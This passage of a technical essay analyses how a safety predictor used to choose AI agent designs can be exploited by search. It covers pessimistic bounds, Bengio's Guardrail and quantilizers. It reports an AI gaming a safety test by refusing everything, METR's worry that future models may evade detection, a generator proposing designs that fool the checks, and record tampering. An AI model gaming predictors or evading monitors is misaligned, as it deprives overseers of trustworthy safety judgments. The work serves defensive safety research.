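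The system could also spend more computation on doubtful queries, for example by generating more explanations, including some that argue the design is dangerous. Suppose this exposes 90% of the designs that the predictor misjudges. A search by independent draws then needs ten times as many candidates to find a misjudged design that escapes detection, so the extra computation protects a short list well. But a program that improves a design part by part may find one with only a few more hours of computing. The system also needs some sign of doubt to trigger the extra computation, and there is none when the predictor is confidently wrong.

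The estimator can also reject arguments with improbable premises. For example, a generator might produce the argument that an agent is safe because its operators will review every action. The estimator can rate that premise separately and reject the argument if the premise is unlikely. This should work well against arguments that depend on one far-fetched claim.

Rejecting whole designs for being improbable is harder, because any new kind of agent is unlike those before it. A simple test for unusual descriptions would also miss the optimized design in the gradient example. Each of its numbers lies one standard deviation from the average, which is ordinary. Its total distance from the average design is √10,000 = 100, the same as for a typical random design. The design is unusual only in how its numbers line up with the predictor's errors, and detecting that requires knowing the errors.

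### Turner's argument against optimizing a rating

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner wrote about AI systems in which an "actor" searches for the plans that a "grader" rates most highly. He argued that developers should avoid all such systems instead of trying to secure them.

He illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first, the boy would behave the same way in either case. But if he cares about her ratings, he notices as he gets cleverer that irrelevant things also affect them. Eventually he looks for whatever would produce the highest rating, which may involve no schoolwork. This happens even though his mother succeeded in giving him the goal she planned.

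Turner considers it a warning sign that the problem persists even for simple goals. A grader for planting flowers is as open to exploitation as one for human values if a superintelligent actor can search through every possible plan. Making the grader smarter along with the actor doesn't reassure him, because the common assumption that judging a plan is easier than inventing one may fail when the inventor knows how the judge works. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These numbers are his personal judgment.

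Turner accepts that the optimizer's curse is mild in cases like thinking of three research projects and picking the most promising. Someone doing this may overrate one of the projects, but is not trying to fool their own judgment. A developer who compares a few designs from a team that never saw the scores is in a similar position. A generator whose training rewards high safety scores is much closer to the actor in Turner's argument.

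Critics answered that the alternative has the same problem in another form. People who try to make an AI care about hard work directly may instill a slightly wrong version of that value, which the AI will then pursue. Someone in the combined system of people and AI still has to make the target accurate enough to withstand a strong optimizer. Turner's defenders replied that an AI with slightly wrong values has no reason to seek out cases where its values differ from human ones, but an actor that wants high grades has a reason to find the grader's mistakes even if its training succeeded completely. The critics countered that complete success would include a grader without exploitable mistakes.

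That dispute is about how to motivate an AI agent, and a developer choosing a design can avoid part of it. The people or programs that write the designs can aim at safety directly, without seeing the scores or being rewarded for them, and the developer can use the predictor only to check the designs afterwards. The final choice still favors overrated designs, but the overrating grows more slowly, as it does with independent proposals. This approach also misses real improvements, such as the extra 8.6 points of true safety that part-by-part search found in the example.

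### Warning signs

Scores that keep rising while independent measures stall are probably the clearest sign that a search has begun to exploit the predictor's errors. In the main example, each extra point of score should bring half a point of true safety. A developer can test this by building ten designs from an early stage of the search and ten from a late stage, then measuring a harm that is common enough to count. If the average score rose by two points between the stages, average true safety should have risen by about one. With ten harmful runs per design, the standard error of that difference is about 0.35, so the developer could usually detect a complete stall.

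The independent measure can test something other than safety. In AgentBreeder, a helpfulness test exposed the refusing scaffold, because an agent that refuses every request can easily look safe but is not useful. Any measure stops being independent once its results influence which designs the search keeps.

An odd winning design is another sign that the search has exploited the predictor's mistakes. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Adam Gleave discussed his research on agents trained to defeat one particular opponent. The winning agents often behaved in ways that looked silly but exploited a bug in the opponent. Similarly, a winning design might have a strange phrase in its description or a component with no obvious function. The developer can remove the odd feature, or describe the design in different words, and score it again. If the score drops sharply when nothing relevant to safety has changed,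 the original score was at least partly error.

The winning score can itself be a sign of such a search. The highest of 1,000 independent scores should lie between about 2.7 and 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, as calculated earlier. If 1,000 evaluations produce a winner at 15 standard deviations, as in the part-by-part search, ordinary luck doesn't explain it. The design could still be excellent, but its score is so far outside the range where the predictor's calibration was checked that good calibration there is little evidence that the score is accurate.

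A developer should also check whether the top-rated designs are concentrated where data are sparse. For each of the 50 best-rated designs, the developer can count the similar agents with known outcomes, then compare these counts with those for the whole list. Some concentration appears even without a guided search. In the earlier example with 500 familiar and 500 unusual designs, about 48 of the top 50 would be unusual only because their scores are noisier. If the share of unusual designs keeps growing from one generation to the next, the search is probably moving toward designs for which the predictor is least accurate. But better designs may also be new, so the developer should test unusual designs further rather than reject them automatically.

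An intelligent generator could avoid all of these signs by proposing designs that look ordinary and score only slightly better than their rivals. METR raises a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to evade detection.

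## Ranking designs by pessimistic bounds

Warning signs appear only after a search has begun to exploit the predictor, but a developer can guard against exploitation in advance by changing how designs are ranked. For each candidate, the developer calculates a *pessimistic bound*, a value that the design's true safety is unlikely to fall below, and builds the design with the highest bound. More noise in a design's rating lowers its bound, so noise no longer helps a design win.

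### The rule and its guarantee

Suppose each design j has a score sⱼ and a margin wⱼ, and its true safety tⱼ lies within wⱼ of the score. The pessimistic bound is

Lⱼ = sⱼ − wⱼ

Let k be the design with the highest bound and i the design with the highest true safety.

1. The true safety of k is at least its bound, so tₖ ≥ Lₖ.
2. No design has a higher bound than k, so Lₖ ≥ Lᵢ.
3. The score of i is at most wᵢ below its true safety, so Lᵢ = sᵢ − wᵢ ≥ tᵢ − 2wᵢ.

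Together these give

tₖ ≥ tᵢ − 2wᵢ

By building k instead of the safest design, the developer loses at most 2wᵢ, the full width of the safest design's own interval.

For a plain ranking by score, the same reasoning gives a maximum loss of wᵢ + wₖ, which includes the winning design's margin. That margin tends to be large, since designs with noisy scores often rank first. The maximum loss for the pessimistic ranking doesn't include it, so a developer can add hundreds of poorly understood designs and hardly weaken the guarantee. However, the guarantee is weak if the safest design is poorly understood, and the rule will then usually choose a better-understood design that may be much worse.

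The first step requires the lower bound to hold for the chosen design. Because nobody knows beforehand which design that will be, the margins have to be wide enough for all the lower bounds to hold at once.

### A worked example with two designs

Suppose design A scores 7 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, while design B scores 8 with a standard deviation of 2. B ranks first on score alone, with an estimated 0.03% chance of serious harm against 0.09% for A. If we subtract the same multiple of each design's standard deviation from its score, A ranks first whenever that multiple exceeds two-thirds.

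The size of the margin depends on the number of candidates. A normal error exceeds z standard deviations with a probability of at most exp(−z²/2). With n candidates, the chance that at least one error does so is at most n × exp(−z²/2), whether or not the errors are independent. Setting this equal to δ, the chance of failure that the developer will accept, gives

z = √( 2 ln(n/δ) )

For 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, z is 4.45. A's bound is then 7 − 4.45 × 0.5 = 4.78, so the evidence supports only the claim that A's risk is below about 0.8%.

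| Candidates | Standard deviations subtracted | Harm at A's bound | Harm at B's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 2.45 | 0.31% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 0.84% | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.80 | 1.6% | 97% |

The formula is slightly too cautious. For exactly normal errors, 3.89 standard deviations are enough for 1,000 candidates, which puts A's figure at 0.63%.

A developer who trusts the predictor's prior can use a much smaller margin. If the scores are exact posterior means, the posterior probability that a design falls below its bound is the same whether or not the design is chosen, so a margin of 1.64 standard deviations gives 95% confidence for a list of any length. With this margin, A's figure is 0.21% and B's is 0.89%.

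Even a developer who only wants the lowest average probability of harm should choose A. Harm rises steeply as true safety falls, so B's bad surprises outweigh its good ones. If the two scores are posterior means and the uncertainty is normal, the average risk is 0.10% for A and 0.23% for B. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which deals with training language models on human feedback, gives a general formula for this kind of adjustment. Its pessimistic form replaces an uncertain reward r with

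−b × ln( average of exp(−r/b) )

For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, this equals m − σ²/(2b), so a smaller b means more pessimism. When risks are small, b = 1 gives almost the same ranking as the average probability of harm. A predictor that reports posterior probabilities of harm therefore already applies a mild penalty for uncertainty.

### Trusting the most alarming plausible theory

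The example takes the standard deviations as given. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a bound from disagreement among theories. Each theory is a full probabilistic account of how the data arise, and it gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member sees, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below the correct member's.

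Some theories fit the data much better than others, so the committee should include only plausible ones. The paper gives two ways to choose them.

The first applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The bound is the harm predicted by whichever theory has the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. The selected theory has at least as large a product and no higher a posterior probability, so it must predict at least as much harm as the true theory. The result doesn't include an estimate of how much data is enough.

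The second bound allows observations to depend on earlier ones and on what the AI system does. Theories are ranked by posterior probability, and a theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm estimate from any plausible theory. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every time and for every proposed action.

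The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. On average, this reciprocal never rises as data arrive. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about such processes, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior is always at least δ times its prior, which is enough for the theory to count as plausible.

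The bound covers every proposed action at once, so it needs no correction for the number of designs. In the example with A and B, each design had its own error, so adding designs made it more likely that at least one bound would fail. Here the only uncertainty is which theory is true, which is the same for all designs.

But higher confidence makes the bound looser. Suppose three theories remain after seeing the data.

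| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted harm from the design |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.01% |
| Second | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Third | 0.1% | 20% |

The average prediction is about 0.04%. With α = 0.01, only the first two theories are plausible, and the bound is 0.1%. But if the true theory has a prior probability of 1%, 95% confidence requires α below 0.0005. The third theory then counts as plausible too, and the bound rises to 20%.

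Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero. In an example from the paper's appendix, a fair coin produces the data, but the only theories considered are that the coin is biased toward heads or biased equally toward tails. The posterior swings between the two and never settles. The results also assume exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for realistic sets of theories.

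Considering the most alarming theory helps when the definition of harm is uncertain. One theory might describe when harm occurs and another when somebody records it, and the data can't distinguish the two until the recording fails. Bengio and colleagues show that if α is small enough, both theories very probably remain plausible until then. If the first theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, a system that respects the bound can avoid tampering even the first time.

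### Testing the bound on an exploding bandit

The 2024 paper tests these bounds on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Each of ten actions has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden code determines which features raise the reward. The 1,024 possible codes serve as the theories. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Each guardrail forbids actions whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns.

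With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as a small α, although the data in this experiment were not independent.

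The experiment gives weak support for pessimism over averaging. Its prior was exactly right, which favors averaging, so it didn't test the case in which a worst-case bound should help most. The useful values of α also had no meaningful guarantee, because 95% confidence with 1,024 equally likely codes requires α to be below about 0.00005. At large values of α, the bound still exceeded the true risk in most cases, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low.

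### The 2026 Guardrail and its option to abstain

The Guardrail in the July 2026 paper withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. It then outputs "noprediction", which can trigger a safe fallback. Bengio and colleagues base these predictions on the averaged posterior rather than the most alarming theory.

Averaging still gives some weight to alarming theories. In the three-theory example, the third theory has a posterior probability of only 0.1% but contributes about half of the average risk. Averaging avoids the jump to 20%, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee.

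A threshold on log-odds limits the relative increase in risk. With a threshold of 0.1, the Guardrail would release an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 1.1%. It would block one that raises the chance from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million, although the first answer adds 5,000 times as much risk. For a design, the corresponding comparison is between building it and building nothing. The developer also needs an absolute limit on the probability of harm, because a small relative increase in a large risk may still be unacceptable.

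Small increases can also add up. If 100 releases each raise the log-odds by 0.09 and the increases add, a risk of 1 in a million grows to about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold on single releases doesn't guarantee the safety of a whole deployment, and they suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. They also assume that abstaining is the cautious option, and say that cases where inaction carries its own risk need a separate analysis. Replacing a flawed agent that is already in use would be one such case.

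### Conservative models in engineering design

Engineers ran into the same selection problem with molecules and robots, where testing each new design is expensive or dangerous. They can train a model on designs already tested, then use gradient ascent to find a new one that the model rates highly. This often produces a design that the model overrates. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports results from a task of designing a four-legged robot's body. The best already-tested design scored 0.565, while the best of 128 designs from plain gradient ascent scored only 0.293.

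Their remedy builds pessimism into the model during training:

1. Start from tested designs and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model, which leads to designs that the model may overrate.
2. Train the model to fit the test results, while also lowering its ratings of the designs from the first step and raising its ratings of the tested ones.
3. Repeat until training ends, then search from the best tested design for the same 50 steps.

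The loss function for the second step is

½ × (squared error on tested designs) + c × (average rating of searched designs − average rating of tested designs)

A larger c makes the model more conservative. Limiting the final search to 50 steps keeps it in the region where training has lowered the ratings. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if c is large enough and the functions are smooth enough, the average rating of the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true value. This bounds only the average, so individual designs can still be overrated.

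Across seven tasks, the conservative models averaged a normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. They were the only method to beat the best tested design on every task. But on a DNA design task, plain gradient ascent scored slightly higher (0.977 against 0.945), so pessimism seems to lower scores when the ordinary model is accurate enough. Another pessimistic method, which used the lowest rating from several trained models, averaged 0.829, no better than the 0.852 from using their mean rating.

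Scoring each of these methods by the best of its 128 submissions makes them all look better than they would to a developer who can build only one agent. The developer would also have to apply the penalty outside an honest Predictor. Lowering the Predictor's answers just because a search found the design would move them away from the posterior they are supposed to approximate.

### Pessimism in best-of-n selection

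*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how much pessimism can help when a reward model picks among a language model's answers. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on answers before selection. Best-of-n selection makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so the average squared error of the chosen answer is at most n × ε², and its average error is at most √n × ε. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, this limit on the average error is 0.1 for 100 answers and 1, the entire range, for 10,000.

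The actual loss can be smaller, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which it grows at roughly this rate. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, these losses are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring other factors.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the n answers to set a cutoff λ, then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its rating exceeds λ. A setting β controls the method's caution by limiting how much more likely any answer can become. Once n is large enough, the guaranteed bound on the loss no longer depends on n, so further sampling can't push performance below a fixed level. With the best β, this bound is within a constant factor of the best possible, but the best β depends on quantities the developer may not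 know, including ε.

The method maximizes the average rating minus β times the *chi-squared divergence*. This divergence is half the average of (P/Q − 1)² over the base distribution Q, where P is the distribution after selection. It detects a failure that the KL divergence misses. In the earlier heavy-tail example, the KL divergence is only about 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence is about 50,000.

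In tests on GSM8K, the pessimistic method avoided the drop in accuracy that occurs with best-of-n as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author with that work, still calls the method too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike. Its own method subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's rating, based on how unusual the answer is. To measure this, the researchers trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and they use its error on a new answer as the penalty. They trained the network only on GSM8K but also tested it on two other sets of reasoning problems. The table shows peak accuracy, followed by accuracy with 512 answers.

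| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on every test. But on the two tests outside the network's training data, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. These results reflect a weak reward model as well as the benefits of caution. A good safety predictor would deserve more weight than this reward model, and the most typical agent design isn't necessarily safe.

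### Searching for errors in the bounds

The margins are estimates too, and ranking by the bound favors designs whose margins are too small. The earlier list had 500 familiar designs, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and 500 unusual ones, with a standard deviation of 2. With correct margins, the pessimistic ranking nearly always puts a familiar design first, with an expected risk of about 0.07%. If the predictor wrongly reports a standard deviation of 0.5 for 50 of the unusual designs, one of those 50 will usually rank first. Its bound will imply a risk of about 0.06% on average, but its expected risk is about 0.37%.

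A blind spot is worse, because the predictor rates an unsafe design as safe and reports little uncertainty. Comparing several models may not reveal the problem, since they can share mistakes, as the Go programs did. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* cites work noting the same limitation in reward models, although combining them pessimistically still helped. A generator that sees the bounds can also search for unsafe designs that the predictor rates as safe. One of the open problems in the 2024 paper is how to ensure that an agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

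A defender of pessimistic bounds can answer that they make it harder for an overrated design to rank first. The design must also be given too small a margin, whereas in a plain ranking a large random error is enough. How much harder depends on whether the two mistakes tend to occur together. The developer can check this on agents with known outcomes by counting how often true safety falls below the bound, especially among the agents with the highest bounds. In the example with 50 wrong margins, an average over all 1,000 designs would hide most of the problem because only 5% of the margins are wrong.

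### Hazards that no theory includes

If a new kind of agent can fail in a way that no theory on the list allows for, the theories may all agree that it is safe, and the margin will be too small. More data may not help, because the posterior can concentrate on the theory that best fits past observations even if that theory is wrong about the new hazard.

One possible reply is to add a crude theory for unknown hazards, such as one that gives every new kind of agent a 10% chance of causing harm in each run. A hundred harmless test runs would cut its posterior odds relative to a theory that predicts no harm by a factor of about 38,000, so testing could soon remove it from the plausible set. But if the crude theory gives only a 0.1% chance of harm per run, the same tests would reduce its odds by only about a tenth, so it would remain plausible and might block every new design. This approach therefore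 works better for frequent harms than for rare catastrophes.

### When no design passes

Strict bounds can also reject designs that are safe enough. In the main example with 1,000 candidates, about ten designs have a true risk below 0.1%. With a margin of 4.45 standard deviations, a design needs a score of 11.36 for its bound to meet that limit. The chance that any candidate scores that high is less than 1 in 1,000.

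Rejecting every design may still be the right decision, because the developer can't tell which ten are safe. If better evidence reduced the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 0.2, the top-rated design would typically pass, with a bound of about 0.09% harm. With independent measurements, this would take about 25 times as much evidence per design. The developer could reduce this work by concentrating on the leading candidates. Similarly, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* mentions a method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger judge.

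The 2024 paper recognizes overcaution as an unsolved problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior to the agent. Demonstrations are easier to provide for everyday actions than for a new kind of agent, which has no safe examples to copy.

A developer should fix the confidence level before seeing the scores. Otherwise, under pressure to build something, they may shrink the margin until a design passes. In the main example, the average winner's bound meets the 0.1% limit once the margin falls to 2.27 standard deviations. At that margin, about 12 of the 1,000 bounds are false, and the winner has only about a one in two chance of meeting the limit.

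## Limiting how hard to search

A margin for uncertainty protects the developer only if it is wide enough, and it probably isn't wide enough for a hazard nobody has thought of. Limiting the search requires no estimate of the predictor's errors. It keeps the choice close to a random draw from the source of the candidates, so if few of the source's designs are dangerous, the developer is unlikely to choose a dangerous one, however badly the predictor misjudges it.

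Without a limit, strong optimization can drive human value to its lowest possible level even if the AI's values are wrong about only one outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI controls two railroad switches, which allow four outcomes. Its values match the operators' for three of them, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Cross and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can happen with any finite set of outcomes that people value differently and none of which they consider perfect. The proof shows only that such harmful values exist, not that training would produce them. Cross and colleagues take it as a reason to build AI systems that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, instead of relying on training alone.

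### Bounds that hold for any pattern of errors

The earlier limit on the chance of choosing a confident mistake works for dangerous designs of any kind. If they make up a share ε of the base distribution and the developer builds the best-rated of n independent draws, then

P(best of n is dangerous) ≤ n × ε

A quantilizer instead picks at random from the best-rated fraction q of the base distribution. In the worst case, every dangerous design falls within that fraction, where dangerous designs then make up a share ε/q. So

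P(quantilizer's pick is dangerous) ≤ ε / q

Both bounds hold whatever the size or distribution of the predictor's errors, even if it rates every dangerous design above every safe one. But they require that the candidates come from the base distribution without any influence from the scores.

A developer can't rank every possible design, but ranking a sample is enough to bound the risk. Suppose a fraction ε of possible designs is dangerous, and the developer draws N designs at random, then picks at random among the k best-rated. The sample contains N × ε dangerous designs on average, and each has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the chosen design is dangerous with probability at most N × ε / k. When k = 1, the developer picks the best-rated design and the bound is N × ε. Picking at random from the top 100 of 1,000 designs has the same bound as picking the best of ten, 10 × ε.

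### Taylor's quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper, as an alternative to AI agents that maximize expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where she worked, summarizes the idea. In her setting the options are actions, and the base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. For agent designs, the procedure is:

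1. Fix the base distribution and the fraction q before scoring anything.
2. Draw N designs independently from the base distribution.
3. Score and rank them.
4. Pick one at random from the best-rated q × N designs.

Taylor's guarantee covers any measure of harm that is never negative, including one that nobody has identified. The expected harm from the quantilizer's pick is at most 1/q times that from a random draw from the base distribution. This limit is ten times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

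The proof compares probabilities. Let D(a) be the probability of design a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Designs outside the top fraction have Q(a) = 0. Designs inside it keep their relative probabilities, but these now have to add up to 1 instead of q, so each grows by a factor of 1/q. (A design on the boundary may grow by less.) Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every design. Multiplying by the cost c(a) and adding over all designs gives

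sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × c(a)

The bound on dangerous picks is the special case in which a dangerous design costs 1 and any other design costs 0.

No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher average score than the quantilizer. If a rule made some design more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, and that design were the only harmful one, the guarantee would fail. Every such rule must therefore cap each design's probability at D(a)/q. The highest average score under these caps comes from giving each design its maximum probability, starting with the top-ranked, until the probabilities sum to 1. Taking the best of 100 draws obeys the same cap as a random pick from the top 1%, but with normally distributed scores it averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer. A divergence penalty sets no comparable cap, which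 is why it failed in the earlier heavy-tail example.

### The blind-spot example with a quantilizer

In the earlier blind-spot example, one design in 1,000 is unsafe but outranks all the others. The table shows the average risk in that example under different rules. Blind-spot designs carry a 50% risk.

| Rule | Upper limit on the chance of a blind-spot design | Average risk without the blind spot | Average risk with the blind spot |
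|---|---|---|---|
| Any design at random | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random pick from the top 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 10% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Best of 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 32% |

Taylor's guarantee alone is much weaker than these figures. A random design has an average risk of 1.6%, so the guarantee only limits the risk of a pick from the top 10% to 16%. For the top 1%, the limit is 160%, which has no effect because a risk can't exceed 100%. To guarantee a risk below 0.1% with the top 10%, the developer would need a source whose designs average below 0.01%, and a random design from that source would already meet the limit. The guarantee therefore can't show that selection makes the agent safer. It limits how much selection can increase the risk if the scores are misleading, but selection is justified only if the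 scores are informative.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how q affects the outcome. A text generator produces three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare bad answer ranks first. A maximizer picks that answer and gets a quality of 0.4. Sampling at random from the generator gives an average quality of 0.74. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% averages 0.80, and one that samples from the top half averages 0.88. If q is 2% or less, the quantilizer always picks the bad answer.

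### When the guarantee is weaker, and an experiment

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that errors in both directions weaken the guarantee. Suppose the predictor's errors average zero over the base distribution and it never underrates a design by more than one point. If every design outside the top 10% is underrated by one point, those inside must be overrated by nine points on average, so an average error of zero gives little protection. The developer needs the average *overrating*, which counts every underrated design as zero. Under quantilization, that average can grow by at most a factor of 1/q.

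If the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation (drawing from the base distribution without selection) still has a guarantee. If the losses have a limit but the unmeasured benefits don't, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with flawed objectives. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its stated objective was to lean forward. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the human demonstrations that scored best on the stated objective. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better at the real task than an agent that fully optimized the stated objective, which exploited the flaw and did badly. But they rarely beat plain imitation. A quantilizer on the top 1% of demonstrations did much better with the hopping robot, but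 on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Limited selection was clearly better than unlimited selection in these tests, but there is only weak evidence that it was better than no selection.

### Fixed lists, quantiles and pass marks

The simplest limit is a fixed number of candidates, which outsiders can check if the developer records every query to the predictor. Drawing candidates from a small source can also limit selection. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which the divergence of best-of-n levels off at ln 2, however large n becomes. A source with two equally likely options behaves this way, since neither option can become more than twice as likely. If a developer starts with 20 vetted designs and compares them all, the chosen design's risk is at most 20 times that of one picked at random from the 20.

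A quantile uses a large sample better, but the developer has to accept the random pick. A developer who dislikes the result and draws again, up to three times in all, raises the bound to 3ε/q. It would help if someone with no stake in which design is chosen made the draw.

Many developers would find it more natural to set a safety threshold, evaluate designs one at a time, and build the first that passes. If designs are drawn independently, this rule is a quantilizer whose q is the share of designs that pass. But developers usually don't know that share beforehand, and a strict threshold can make it tiny.

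The chosen design also tends to be worse than its score. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) defines this effect as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone picks an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Marks considers it more general than the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse because it requires neither rival bidders nor a comparison among options. Estimation errors can make a design just below the threshold pass or one just above it fail. Very safe designs are rare, so more designs pass wrongly than fail wrongly.

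The next table applies two thresholds to the main example. Its middle columns leave out the blind spot, which the last column adds.

| Highest rated harm allowed | Share of designs that pass | Harm at the accepted design's average score | Harm at its average true safety | Chance of a blind-spot design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.06% | 0.24% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.007% | 0.08% | 64% |

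With the 0.1% threshold, only about one accepted design in eight has a true risk below 0.1%. Tightening the threshold to 0.01% corrects for the noise, so the average accepted design meets the 0.1% limit. But so few ordinary designs pass that most accepted designs come from the blind spot. The developer can avoid this by also capping the number of draws. With the 0.01% threshold and at most 20 draws, the chance of building a blind-spot design is at most 2%, but the search will usually end with nothing to build.

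Economic models also give reasons to demand a clear lead but not perfection. Rasmusen (1992) argues that if valuations are noisy and the status quo is better than a random innovation, a firm should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better than the status quo, and that more successful firms should demand more. For a developer, the status quo may be an existing agent with a good record, or no agent at all. Langendorf and Burgess (2025), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, prove that when search time is limited, the best threshold for accepting an option is finite and above the average reward. A developer whose predictor can be exploited has a reason to stop searching beyond the limited time in their model.

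### Stopping a guided search early

The bound n × ε does not apply to a guided search. In the earlier part-by-part search, the program kept the best of ten versions for each of 100 parts. Each choice can make a version up to ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so a whole design can be up to 100 times as likely after two parts and 10^100 times as likely after all 100. A developer who accepts a factor of 100 would have to stop after two parts, with an average gain of 0.44 points. Choosing the best of 100 independent designs gains 3.6 points at the same factor.

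The same multiplication happens across a series of decisions. If a developer picks a training recipe from the top 10%, then an objective from the top 10%, then a model from the top 10%, harms that depend on only one choice grow by at most ten times, but harms that depend on all three can grow by up to 1,000 times. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more hopeful argument for stopping early. In their model, random behavior is harmless because real damage takes skill, while a very capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause a catastrophe. They show that the right limit on capability both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Their limit applies to the agent's competence rather than to the number of designs a developer compares, but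 in both cases a moderate amount of optimization can be better than none or a lot.

The developer still has to find the right amount of search. One option is to stop when independent measurements of safety no longer improve. This works if safety declines gradually as the search gets harder, but not if the safety predictor has a rare blind spot.

### Choosing a mostly safe source

All of these rules depend on ε being small, but a developer can rarely measure it well enough. If 300 random designs from the source turn out to be safe, the developer can be 95% confident that ε is below 1%. For a pick from the top 1% of designs to have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous, ε must be below 0.01%, and showing that would take about 30,000 safe designs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says quantilizers let people specify a safe class of actions without trusting each action in it, but it also raises the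 question of how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents with a given threshold and leaves open when an agent could set the threshold itself.

A source can also be mostly safe for a reason the developer can inspect. For example, every design in it might be a small variation on an agent with a long record of harmless use, or might lack the access needed to do serious damage. Such a reason can support a smaller ε than sampling can, provided it still holds for the best-rated designs.

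Human proposals, a common suggestion, seem reasonable for tasks that people already do, because most ordinary human actions are not catastrophic. But proposing a design for a superhuman agent is not an ordinary action, and nobody has a record of how such proposals turn out. If half of them were dangerous, even a random pick from the top half could be dangerous every time. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary options tend to be either very good or very bad, which may well be true of designs for powerful agents.

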